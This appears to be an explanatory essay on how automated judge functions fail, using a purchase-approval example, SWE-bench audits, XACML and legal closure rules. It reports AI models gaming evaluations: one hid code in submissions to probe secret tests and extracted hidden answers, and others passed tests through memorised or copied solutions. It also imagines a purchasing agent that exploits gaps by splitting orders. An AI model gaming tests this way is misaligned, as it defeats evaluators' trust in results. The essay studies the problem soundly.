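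Suppose an approved supplier opens an office in Kuwait and quotes 450 dinars for a projector. That is nearly $1,500, but the code copies only the number 450 into `price`, and J accepts the order. The later rules never receive the currency, so rewriting them would not help.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Its developers wanted to change how a database client handles passwords, and the new method works only if the password is text. The tests tried only text passwords, so 25 patches (sets of code changes) written by AI agents passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

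The $500 limit causes a different problem when the agent proposes to return a $4,000 server for a refund. The company records refunds as negative totals, and −4,000 is less than 500, so J lets the agent return the server without a signature. The finance department was thinking of purchases, where a lower total means less money at risk, but every negative total also falls under the limit, however large the refund.

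Next, the agent finds an online marketplace that names the seller only after payment, so the order's list of suppliers is empty. Python's `all` returns True for an empty list because no item in it fails the check, so J accepts a $300 order from an unidentified seller.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the department later adds a rule at the top that accepts any order for first-aid supplies, with bandages in mind. The agent then proposes $9,000 worth of defibrillators from an unapproved supplier, with no signature. The new rule accepts this order, but two old ones reject it. Since the code stops at the first rule that matches, J accepts. J would have rejected the order if the programmer had put the new rule below the old ones, and nobody in the finance department decided which should take priority.

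The line marked "no rule applied" is the fall-through branch, which handles any order that matches none of the rules. In the eight-case table, every order that reaches it has a manager's signature. But some data software fills a blank price with NaN ("not a number"), and both `NaN <= 500` and `NaN > 500` are False. An unsigned order with a blank price from an approved supplier therefore reaches this branch too. The third rule would have rejected it if the programmer had written `not price <= 500` instead of `price > 500`, which is equivalent for every ordinary number. The strict version returns False either way, but in a version that accepts by default, the choice between these two expressions determines whether the company buys something at an unknown price.

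Finally, the list of approved suppliers may be offline. Reading it then causes an error, the `except` branch returns False, and the log shows the same verdict as for a forbidden purchase. A programmer who is tired of outages blocking every purchase might change that branch to return True, and J would then accept any order during an outage.

If J has to run an output to judge it, the output can interfere with the verdict. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe an early evaluation of automatic repairs to the interpreter for PHP, a programming language. The test setup used the repaired interpreter to help judge the interpreter's own tests.

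### Rules that pass because nothing triggers them

The empty supplier list is an example of vacuous truth. A statement of the form "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, and "every X is Y" is true when there are no Xs. This is usually harmless, as when an order for paper satisfies the rule "if the order contains batteries, it includes a shipping certificate". It becomes a problem when the authors expected X to occur and treated passing the rule as evidence of Y.

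Hardware engineers met this problem in model checking, a method of proving that a system satisfies a specification on all possible inputs. A typical specification requires that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A circuit in which no request ever occurs satisfies it vacuously, even if the part that issues grants is broken. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, quote Ilan Beer and colleagues, who found that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The 20% figure comes from one group's hardware projects in the 1990s, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for AI specifications.

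A standard check for vacuity is to make the specification harder to satisfy and see whether the system still passes. Replacing "grant" with "false" makes the example require that no request ever occurs. If the circuit satisfies this version too, the word "grant" contributed nothing to the original pass. Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, a guide to a current tool for verifying blockchain programs, describes a similar option. The tool checks each rule a second time with its assertions replaced by a single impossible one at the end, and if that assertion also passes, the first pass was meaningless.

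Ball and Kupferman extend the idea to tests in which the specification is a Boolean function of a system's input and output, as J is. In their definition, a set of tests passes vacuously if some branch of the specification never runs. Suppose the finance department tries J on 1,000 past orders, all cheap and from approved suppliers. J accepts every order at the first rule, so the department learns nothing about the other rules. The unused branches may mean that the department needs more varied tests, or that the system can never produce the cases those branches were written for.

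This check takes little effort and is worth running, but it only covers branches that exist, so it can't detect that J has no branch for refunds. It would also miss the anonymous marketplace seller, because the line containing `all` runs for every order.

A system with a valid proof can still fail because of errors in the specification or in the code around the verified part. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found none in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered. It is almost a decade old and covers three research systems, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.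 J also has connecting code. Even if someone proved that its three rules match the finance department's table, the line `price = o.total` would still lose the currency.

### What a trained classifier does instead

The finance department could also train a classifier instead of writing rules. A classifier is a program that would learn from past orders and whether managers approved them. It might correctly reject the one-dollar trial subscription because managers had rejected similar subscriptions, even if nobody had written a rule about renewals.

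When an order is unlike anything in the training data, the classifier extrapolates from patterns that held for ordinary orders. There is no fall-through branch to inspect and usually no single line to blame. An engineer can find out why the explicit J accepted a negative price by reading one inequality, whereas a classifier's verdict may depend on thousands of learned numbers. (Detecting that an order is unlike the training data is a separate problem.)

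Automated program repair, in which software proposes patches for bugs, provides some evidence about such extrapolation. Researchers have built many checkers to predict whether a patch that passes its tests is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study that applied nine of them to 1,988 patches from the repair tool PraPR. The learned classifiers did worse on these patches than on the kinds they were developed for. Only 83 of the patches were correct, so a useless checker that rejected every patch would have been right 96% of the time. False acceptances and false rejections therefore need to be counted separately.

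Hand-written rules that measure code similarity also got worse on the PraPR patches. Wu and colleagues describe another rule, based on the idea that a good repair should barely change how a program behaves on tests it already passed. In one sample, the rule kept all 29 correct patches and removed 62 of 110 incorrect ones. But it also rejected 16 of 194 patches written by human developers, because some valid repairs reorganize a program substantially.

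### Correct work that the tests reject

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks for AI systems that uses tests as its judge function. The input is a problem description and a copy of the software, and the output is a patch. The verdict is True if the patch passes all the task's tests. Human programmers wrote most of these tests to check their own solutions, so other correct solutions are, in effect, unforeseen outputs.

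In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of the 500. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked every issue they flagged. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

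That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are one reason a model might keep failing, so this group should contain an unusually large share of them. The 59.4% is 82 problems, which would be 16.4% of the full benchmark if the other 362 were all sound. The real rate could be higher, since a model can sometimes pass an unfair test by guessing or remembering what it requires.

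In 49 of the 138 problems, the tests required details of the original solution. One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. A patch that uses another name causes an import error, which SWE-bench records as a failure whether or not the patch solves the problem.

In another 26 problems, the tests checked things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmers fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three. A model that fixed only the fault described would fail. OpenAI assigned the remaining seven problems to a miscellaneous category.

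Unfair tests also reward knowledge of the tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Scores on such tasks partly measure whether a model saw the original solution in training, which is one reason OpenAI stopped reporting them. The research organization Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

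METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports a much lower figure in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a patch to a project. METR asked maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues.

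The two results are compatible because OpenAI counted problems whose tests would reject some correct solution, while METR counted patches that had failed but deserved to pass. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong. The maintainers were also deciding whether they would merge a patch, which is a higher standard than whether it works. METR's sample is small, but it suggests that the 59.4% is a poor guide to how often a failed attempt was correct.

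OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates the share at about 30%. A LessWrong post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, describes an independent audit of the whole set that puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

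"Broken" is a broader term than "unsolvable". It includes tasks with tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass, which human reviewers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. Models also pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken ones. Copying may explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

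### Wrong work that the tests accept

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) rechecked patches from three AI coding tools that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original programmers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues also ran the rest of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

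They then looked for errors that the existing tests would miss. Their program, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write a new test that either the AI tool's patch or the original human patch fails. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. One of these was supposed to fix a mathematics library that wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates whenever a certain setting was off. The patch skipped the check when the setting was off, so the library also stopped reporting coordinates that really were imaginary.

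A patch that behaves differently from the human patch may still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 such patches and were certain that 28.6% were wrong. Wu and colleagues give the full counts as 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. From these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' reported scores by just over 6 percentage points. This estimate counts none of the uncertain patches as wrong, so it may well be too low.

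Yu and colleagues tested a larger set, 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. Their strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth. They examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

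Their 19.78% falls between the 11% of patches that Wang and colleagues found were probably wrong and the 29.6% that behaved differently. The agreement is loose because the studies used different agents, but both found too many false acceptances to dismiss as rare accidents.

METR's reviewers were harsher. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without being told who had written them. They would merge only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were for coding style, which the tests were not designed to check. Whether such a patch is a false acceptance depends on whether J* is defined by whether the patch works or by whether the project would want it. METR also notes that the AI systems had no chance to respond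 to comments, as a human programmer would.

Automated tests can also accept an output that bypasses the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

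| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's behaviour is identical in all three rows, and the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest only because the cheating attempts are scored differently. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts is especially uninformative because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Even the standard method depends on a second judgment about which attempts were cheating, and that judgment can also be wrong.

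### Why a search finds the errors

Suppose J falsely accepts 1 in 1,000 of the outputs that a system might propose. If the system proposes one output and J checks it, the chance of a false acceptance is 0.1%. If it makes 1,000 independent proposals, the chance that at least one is a false acceptance is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63.

With 5,000 proposals, the chance is above 99%, even though J is exactly as accurate as before. A system can make this many attempts by revising its order after each rejection and resubmitting it, even if nobody intended a search.

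The 63% is the chance that the search encounters a false acceptance. Whether the system uses that output depends on how many correct ones it finds. If 1 proposal in 100 is correct and accepted, correct proposals outnumber false acceptances by ten to one, and about 9% of accepted proposals are wrong. With the same judge function on a harder task, where only 1 proposal in 10,000 is correct, false acceptances outnumber correct proposals by ten to one, and about 91% of accepted proposals are wrong.

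Fan Long and Martin Rinard found this pattern in two older program-repair tools. Wu and colleagues report that, among the patches these tools could generate, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A tool that accepted an early passing patch found fewer correct repairs when it searched a larger set of patches.

Assuming that proposals are independent is also a mild assumption, because most AI systems can learn from a rejection. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 programming tasks in which a model revised its patches after seeing their results on automatically generated tests. The researchers held back the benchmark's own tests for the final evaluation. Before revision, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the generated tests, and 50 of those failed the final evaluation. After revision, 251 passed and 64 of those failed. Revision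 increased the number of accepted patches by 22 and the number of wrong patches among them by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13.

So revision did produce more correct patches, but far fewer than the number of accepted patches suggested. Wu and colleagues caution that the result applies to this method of revision and doesn't show that feedback from tests always makes repairs worse.

If the purchasing agent also earns a reward for low prices, it reaches J's false acceptances even faster. Besides the trial subscription, it will favour any listing that looks impossibly cheap, which may well be a mistake or a fraud. It does this just by ranking the accepted orders by price, without needing to know which of them J was wrong to accept.

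### Why patching one exploit leaves others

The obvious fix for a bad order, a rule against it, can leave the agent other ways to get the same result. To stop the agent from splitting a $900 purchase in two, the finance department might add up all orders from the same supplier on the same day. The agent can then place one order on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday. If the department totals each supplier's orders by week, the agent can use two suppliers. Each patch relies on a detail of the last exploit, such as the date or the supplier's name. The department cares whether the orders serve a single need, and J has no input that represents this.

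Such patches can be slow to help. If 1 in 1,000 proposals is falsely accepted, and these false acceptances come from 20 equally common exploits, removing one exploit lowers the chance of finding a false acceptance in 1,000 tries from 63% to 61%. Removing ten still leaves a 39% chance. To bring it below 1%, the department would have to reduce the rate of false acceptance to about 1 in 100,000. And since the agent tends to find the most common exploits first, the remaining ones also take reviewers longer to find.

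The history of SWE-bench Verified is similar. An earlier project, UTBoost, tried to repair the benchmark by using language models to write additional tests, and it strengthened 10 of the 500 tasks. Yu and colleagues found that UTBoost's tests reject 105 of the 11,041 passing patches, while their own tests reject 2,184. UTBoost had therefore left most of the known false acceptances in place.

Yu and colleagues did better partly by searching for exploits themselves. Their method has a language model write patches that pass the existing tests but contain a subtle error, and then write tests to reject those patches. Before this step, their new tests had strengthened 198 tasks. They wrote some of those tests to run code that earlier tests had missed, but running a line of code does not help if no test checks what it produces. The deliberately wrong patches brought the total to 251.

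Additional tests can also cause false rejections. When Yu and colleagues checked their work by hand, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests that required details of the original human solution, and they had to correct those tests. Similarly, a purchasing rule against split orders would block an employee who honestly needs two cheap things from the same shop on the same day.

Yu and colleagues' method also needs a correct reference solution for every task, because it alters that solution and compares the results with the original. The finance department has no reference verdict for an order it has never imagined. It could still ask a language model to invent strange orders that J accepts, which would probably turn up the refund and the dinars fairly quickly, but somebody would have to decide which of those orders the company wants.

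## Accepting or rejecting by default when no rule applies

The finance department can't foresee every order, but it can decide in advance what happens when no rule applies. Default-permit accepts every case the rules don't cover, and default-deny rejects them all. The lenient and strict versions of J already contain these defaults.

### Two closure rules

Legal theorists call such a provision a closure rule. Sucar, in *Regla de clausura y contingencia del derecho* (2009), defines it as a rule that gives a status, such as permitted or prohibited, to every action that the rest of the system leaves without one. It refers to the other rules and applies only after they have failed to give an answer. For the purchasing specification, the two closure rules are:

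- Default-permit: if no rule rejects the order, accept it.
- Default-deny: if no rule accepts the order, reject it.

The written rules don't cover three cases, all with a manager's signature: a $600 chair from an approved supplier, and a $30 cable and a $5,000 laptop from unapproved ones. Default-permit accepts all three orders, so together with the written rules it lets a manager's signature authorise any purchase. Default-deny rejects all three, so a signature never changes the verdict.

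A finance department seems unlikely to choose either policy. It would have had no reason to mention signatures in two of its three rules if they authorised nothing. And if a manager's signature authorised every purchase, the list of approved suppliers would restrict only purchases without one. Six other functions also fit the written rules, but a uniform default excludes them all because each accepts some of the cases the rules don't cover and rejects others.

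Sucar says that a closure rule should ideally also avoid creating contradictions. Applying one to an incomplete description can create them. No rule rejects every unsigned order, because a cheap one from an approved supplier needs no signature. Applying default-permit to the description "unsigned order" would therefore make J accept all unsigned orders, including those that the second and third rules reject. No rule accepts every unsigned order either, so default-deny would make J reject them all, including a $40 box of paper that the first rule accepts. The remedy is to apply the default only to complete rows of the table, where the values of A, P and M are all known.

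### Whether silence already means permission

Default-permit needs a justification, even though it can seem obvious that an order is allowed if nothing forbids it. Hans Kelsen used this principle to argue that law has no gaps, and Alchourrón and Bulygin answered that "permitted" has two senses. Their reasoning, which Sucar sets out in more detail, shows where the principle goes wrong.

They first distinguish norms from statements about norms. A norm permits, requires or prohibits something, while a statement about norms describes what a particular set of rules contains. Within a norm, "permitted" and "not prohibited" mean the same thing, so a rule against rejecting an order is also a rule to accept it.

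A statement about norms can be negated in two ways. The opposite of "the rules reject this chair" could be "no rule rejects this chair" or "the rules forbid rejecting this chair". For the $600 chair, the first is true and the second is false. Someone who infers the second from the first has added a rule that nobody wrote.

Alchourrón and Bulygin distinguish two senses of "permitted" in the principle that whatever is not prohibited is permitted. An action is weakly permitted if no rule prohibits it, and strongly permitted if some rule permits it. In the weak sense, the principle is trivial and fills no gaps, because an action that falls in a gap is already weakly permitted. In the strong sense, the principle means that some rule permits every action that isn't prohibited. This assumes that the system is complete, so nobody can use it to prove that all systems are.

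The same reasoning would support default-deny equally well. No rule accepts the chair, so one could call it "weakly prohibited", though Alchourrón and Bulygin set this expression aside as unusual. The absence of a rule accepting or rejecting the chair therefore favours neither default.

Kelsen later also argued that when no general rule supports a plaintiff's claim, the court rejects it and thereby applies the legal order as a whole. Sucar interprets this as an appeal to a closure rule addressed to judges. He objects that such a rule exists only where people have adopted it, and that "reject" is ambiguous. Suppose no rule covers cycling in public parks and X asks a judge to stop Z from cycling there. If the judge dismisses the claim on its merits, Z may cycle. If the judge declines to rule, and would also decline if Z asked for permission, the law still has no answer, and X and Z may well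 end up fighting about it. Sucar concludes that only a rule requiring judges to dismiss such claims on their merits closes the legal system.

*Mind the (Legal) Gap. Completeness and Closure of Normative Systems* reports that Ruiz Manero and Bayón have argued that the rules addressed to judges are always complete, even where the rules addressed to citizens are not. The paper denies that logic or the concept of law guarantees this.

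A default gives a judge function a verdict but no evidence that the verdict is the intended one. Adding "return True" as the last line of J doesn't make it more likely that the finance department wants the chair. If the department knowingly chose the default itself, that choice shows which kind of error it would rather risk, but not what it would decide about this chair if asked.

### Why security engineers reject by default

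Computer security has long favored default-deny. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder list eight principles for designing mechanisms to protect stored information. One, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page in *Principles*, for a university course on computer security.

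Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for denying access unless a rule permits it. In a large system, the designers will inevitably give some objects too little thought, and it is safer if nobody can reach those objects. Designers also have to argue for each permission, rather than think of everything that could go wrong, as they would if they listed exclusions.

The other reason is that mistakes in the mechanism itself are easier to notice under default-deny. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse somebody who should have access, and that person will soon complain, whereas a bug in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose a programmer misspells the paper supplier's name on a list of approved suppliers. J rejects the next order for paper, and an employee complains that afternoon. If the programmer instead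 misspells a name on a list of banned suppliers, J lets that supplier's orders through, and the employee who receives the goods has no reason to complain. Default-deny thus works a little like a penalty default in contract law, because it gives somebody a reason to speak up.

That advantage is weaker when an AI agent places the orders. If J rejects the usual paper supplier, the agent may buy from another approved supplier at a higher price. The paper arrives, nobody complains, and the mistake stays in the code. To keep the advantage, the company would have to log rejected proposals and have somebody read the log.

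When a computer denies access to a file, the file stays as it was, which is usually harmless. An AI system's refusal may not be as harmless, depending on what the system does instead.

### How access-control languages treat silence

Organisations that write thousands of access rules need a systematic way to handle gaps and conflicts. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is a standard for writing such rules. It separates the decision point, which evaluates the rules, from the enforcement point, which grants or refuses access.

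Each rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny, and can have a target and a condition that determine which requests it covers. A rule returns its effect if a request meets both, NotApplicable if the request fails either one, and Indeterminate if an error prevents the evaluation. The decision point can return any of these four values, so its log, unlike J's, shows whether a rule denied a request or no rule covered it.

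A policy usually contains several rules, and a combining algorithm turns their results into one decision. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list four standard algorithms in XACML. Permit-overrides and deny-overrides give priority to Permit and Deny respectively, first-applicable uses the first rule or policy that applies, and only-one-applicable returns an error if more than one policy applies. They warn that the XACML standard defines its semantics in English, which can lead to misinterpretation, and propose a formal version. XACML 3.0 adds two algorithms, deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny, that always return Permit or Deny, even when no rule applies.

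The table shows the results of applying five of these algorithms to two purchase orders. No rule covers the signed order for a $600 chair. The first-aid rule at the top of the list accepts the unsigned order for the $9,000 defibrillators, and two other rules reject it.

| Combining algorithm | $600 chair (no rule applies) | $9,000 defibrillators (rules conflict) |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | NotApplicable | Deny |
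| Permit-overrides | NotApplicable | Permit |
| First-applicable | NotApplicable | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Deny | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | Deny |

Deny-unless-permit rejects the chair because no rule accepts it, but it approves the defibrillators because one rule accepts them, even though two others reject them. Permit-unless-deny accepts the chair and rejects the defibrillators. Choosing a default for when no rule applies is separate from choosing which rule wins in a conflict, so a company that wants to be cautious about both needs to combine deny-overrides with an enforcement point that refuses anything except Permit.

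In XACML, an OASIS standard, a deny-biased enforcement point refuses a request unless the decision is Permit, and a permit-biased one allows it unless the decision is Deny. The standard leaves the basic type's behaviour undefined when the decision is NotApplicable or Indeterminate, so whoever builds it has to choose. The four decision values can record that the rules were silent, but the request still either goes through or doesn't, unless the system passes it to a person.

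XACML can also return NotApplicable because information is missing. Suppose a rule denies orders from a blacklisted supplier, and the agent proposes to buy from the online marketplace that names its seller only after payment. By default, XACML treats the missing value as an empty collection, which matches nothing, so the blacklist rule returns NotApplicable, as it would for an order from a reputable supplier. Turning on the MustBePresent setting makes the rule return Indeterminate instead, but a permit-biased enforcement point still lets the order through, because Indeterminate isn't Deny.

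The four values are likely to remain. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), a committee draft, makes XACML the XML form of a new language called ACAL, and OASIS's draft of ACAL keeps all four.

### When accepting is cheaper than rejecting

Saltzer and Schroeder assume that wrongly allowing access is worse than wrongly refusing it. This is often true, but how much worse also matters, as does the probability of harm.

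Let p be the probability that an unsettled case is harmful, meaning that J* would reject it. Wrongful acceptance costs H, wrongful rejection costs B, and correct verdicts cost nothing. If J accepts, the expected cost is pH. If J rejects, the case is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)B. Accepting is cheaper when

pH < (1 − p)B,

which rearranges to

p < B / (B + H).

Suppose a bad order costs the company $1,000 and blocking a good one wastes $10 of somebody's time. J should reject an unsettled order if the chance that it is bad is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. An order that is 98% likely to be fine has a 2% chance of being bad, so J should reject it. If a bad order cost only $100, the threshold would be about 9%, and if both errors cost the same, it would be 50%.

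Default-deny follows here from the ratio of H to B, so a company with different costs should use default-permit for the same unsettled orders. The rule assumes that the company minimises average cost. If a single $1,000 loss would bankrupt the company, it should use a lower threshold or include the cost of bankruptcy in H.

Estimating p is the hard part, because the department can look up how often ordinary orders went wrong but has no such record for an unforeseen order. If 1% of some kind of order were harmful, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 300 harmless ones in a row, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The department would therefore need roughly 300 harmless orders, and no harmful ones, to be only 95% confident that p was below 1%, and that kind of order would no longer be unforeseen by then.

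Default-deny also prevents the department from collecting this evidence, since it never learns whether a rejected order would have gone well. Default-permit does produce evidence, but the company bears whatever harm the bad orders cause. The department could have people review a sample of rejected orders, which is slower but doesn't put $1,000 at risk each time.

An AI agent that optimises for something makes p higher than it is for a typical case. Suppose there are 1,000 possible orders that no rule covers, and 5 of them are harmful. For an order picked at random, p is 0.5%, which is below the threshold. Accepting costs $5 on average, and rejecting costs $9.95. Now suppose the agent looks for low prices and 4 of the 5 harmful orders are among the ten cheapest, because hidden fees and fraud often come with a low advertised price. If the agent picks one of those ten, p is 40%. Accepting then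 costs $400 on average, and rejecting costs $6.

Therefore, p should be the probability of harm among the orders the agent would propose under the chosen default. We can't estimate it using records from a period when J rejected every order that the rules didn't settle, because the agent had little to gain by proposing such orders then.

### Different defaults for different stakes

Using one default for every silent case is usually wasteful because the threshold depends on B and H. Suppose each of the three silent purchasing cases comes up 1,000 times, with the same costs of $1,000 and $10, and the department knows how often each is harmful. The expensive orders from approved suppliers are harmful 0.5% of the time, the cheap ones from unapproved suppliers 0.7%, and the expensive ones from unapproved suppliers 6%.

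Default-permit accepts 72 harmful orders, which costs $72,000. Default-deny blocks 2,928 harmless orders, which costs $29,280. A mixed policy, J, accepts the first two kinds of order and rejects the third. It accepts 12 harmful orders and blocks 940 harmless ones, which costs $21,400. J is "return M or (A and P)" with one exception, which someone has to notice and write.

The department is unlikely to know p so precisely, but it may have a fair idea of the stakes. Goods that it can return for a refund have a low H, so a wrong acceptance does little damage. The figures below are only illustrative.

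| Unsettled order | H | B | Accept if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture that the seller will take back | $20 | $10 | 33% |
| Non-refundable equipment | $1,000 | $10 | 1% |
| Non-refundable part for a stopped production line | $1,000 | $1,000 | 50% |
| Service that needs the company's bank login | $1,000,000 | $10 | 0.001% |

Someone who can't tell whether p is 2% or 20% can still accept the furniture and refuse to hand over the bank login. The production line example shows that delay can be expensive too, and that refusing isn't automatically the careful option.

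Legal systems also use different closure rules for different matters. In Argentina, as Sucar describes it, the constitution contains a general rule that permits whatever the law doesn't prohibit. A criminal court must dismiss a complaint about conduct that no criminal law defines as an offence. Under the Civil Code in force when he wrote, judges had to decide civil disputes even if no law addressed them, using the spirit of the law, analogous laws and general principles. One could explain the criminal rule by the harm of punishing people for conduct that no law had prohibited, though Sucar doesn't argue this.

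Defaults that depend on stakes still require J to recognise the stakes. The one-dollar trial subscription looks like the safest order because J's code reads only today's charge. A rule that is lenient about returnable goods relies on a field marked "returnable", and a seller could fill it in falsely or go out of business before the refund. Cheap, reversible orders can also add up to an expensive and irreversible one, as when the agent buys a server in parts. Stakes are often easier to recognise than harm, but J may still misread them in an unforeseen case.

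### What the system does instead

So far, rejecting an order has meant that no order goes out. Melo and colleagues specify what their filter does after a rejection. J checks each output the AI model computes, and the filter passes on the output if J accepts it or replaces it with a dummy output that J does accept. The combined system then satisfies J on every input, provided that the model always halts. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that running J takes extra time and that the dummy output may make the system less accurate.

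Their guarantee depends on the assumption that J accepts at least one output for every input. The filter must also be able to produce such an output, which the assumption doesn't ensure. If the filter always uses the same null output, J must accept that output in every situation. If the null output varies with the input, somebody has to write a procedure for finding the right one, and that procedure can have its own gaps and errors.

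Melo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classifier that estimates the probability that an image shows a cat. Its raw output might be 1.3, which is not a valid probability, so a clipping function replaces it with 1. The program can easily produce a valid output every time because any number between 0 and 1 is allowed, though the estimate may be poor.

Purchasing is harder than it seems, because a company can always send no order but may still owe money if it does nothing. Suppose an employee has signed up for the trial subscription, and the agent proposes to cancel it on the last day before it renews at $900 a month. The supplier's form treats a cancellation as a new order for $0 from a department that isn't on the approved list. No manager has signed, so J rejects it. The filter then substitutes "do nothing", which J approves, and the company owes $900 even though the system has satisfied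 J throughout.

A filter that rejects by default in effect accepts the null output by default, because it lets that output through whenever it blocks something else. The null output is probably the one used most often in any strange situation, so it deserves more scrutiny than anything else the filter accepts.

The cost rule has to change accordingly. Let N be the harm that the null output causes regardless of what it replaces, such as a late fee when the company doesn't pay a suspicious invoice on time. Rejecting now costs (1 − p)B + N, so accepting is cheaper when

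p < (B + N) / (B + H).

With H = $1,000 and B = $10, a late fee of N = $500 raises the threshold from about 1% to just over 50%. If N is greater than H, accepting is cheaper at any value of p. Default-deny therefore makes sense only where the null output does much less harm than the outputs it replaces.

To make systems halt, Melo and colleagues recommend keeping the number of final states small enough, at about 2^5 (32), for human specialists to examine each one carefully. The same advice would suit null outputs. Specialists could examine 32 outputs, but they would also have to consider every situation in which the system might use them, and they can't do this for situations they haven't foreseen.

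### The Cruise pullover

On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a driverless taxi's fallback action, meant to reduce risk, seriously injured a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) filed a report on the accident with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report for its clients, Cruise and General Motors, and it mainly examines what Cruise told regulators. It also includes a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the report and the analysis to reconstruct the accident from the standpoint of safety engineering.

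A woman was crossing the street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. According to Koopman, the Cruise car began to brake just before it hit her at 18.6 mph, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact with her underneath.

About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, as Cruise also says in its own statement, and it began a pullover manoeuvre to get out of traffic. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet, but it detected a wheel slipping and slowed to a stop. The woman's body had caused the slipping, though the software never identified this.

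The published accounts don't describe a judge function inside the car, but the pullover served as a null output, because it was what the car did when it could no longer drive normally. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the term refers to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the risk doesn't have to be objectively minimal. After an ordinary side impact, leaving the traffic lane may well be safer than blocking it, but with a person under the car it was far more dangerous.

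The software applied its response for side impacts to another kind of collision. Nothing suggests that it lacked a rule for collisions. Alchourrón and Bulygin use the term "gap of knowledge" for cases where the rules are clear but someone lacks the facts to tell which one applies. The car's case was worse because its software misidentified the collision and acted on that error.

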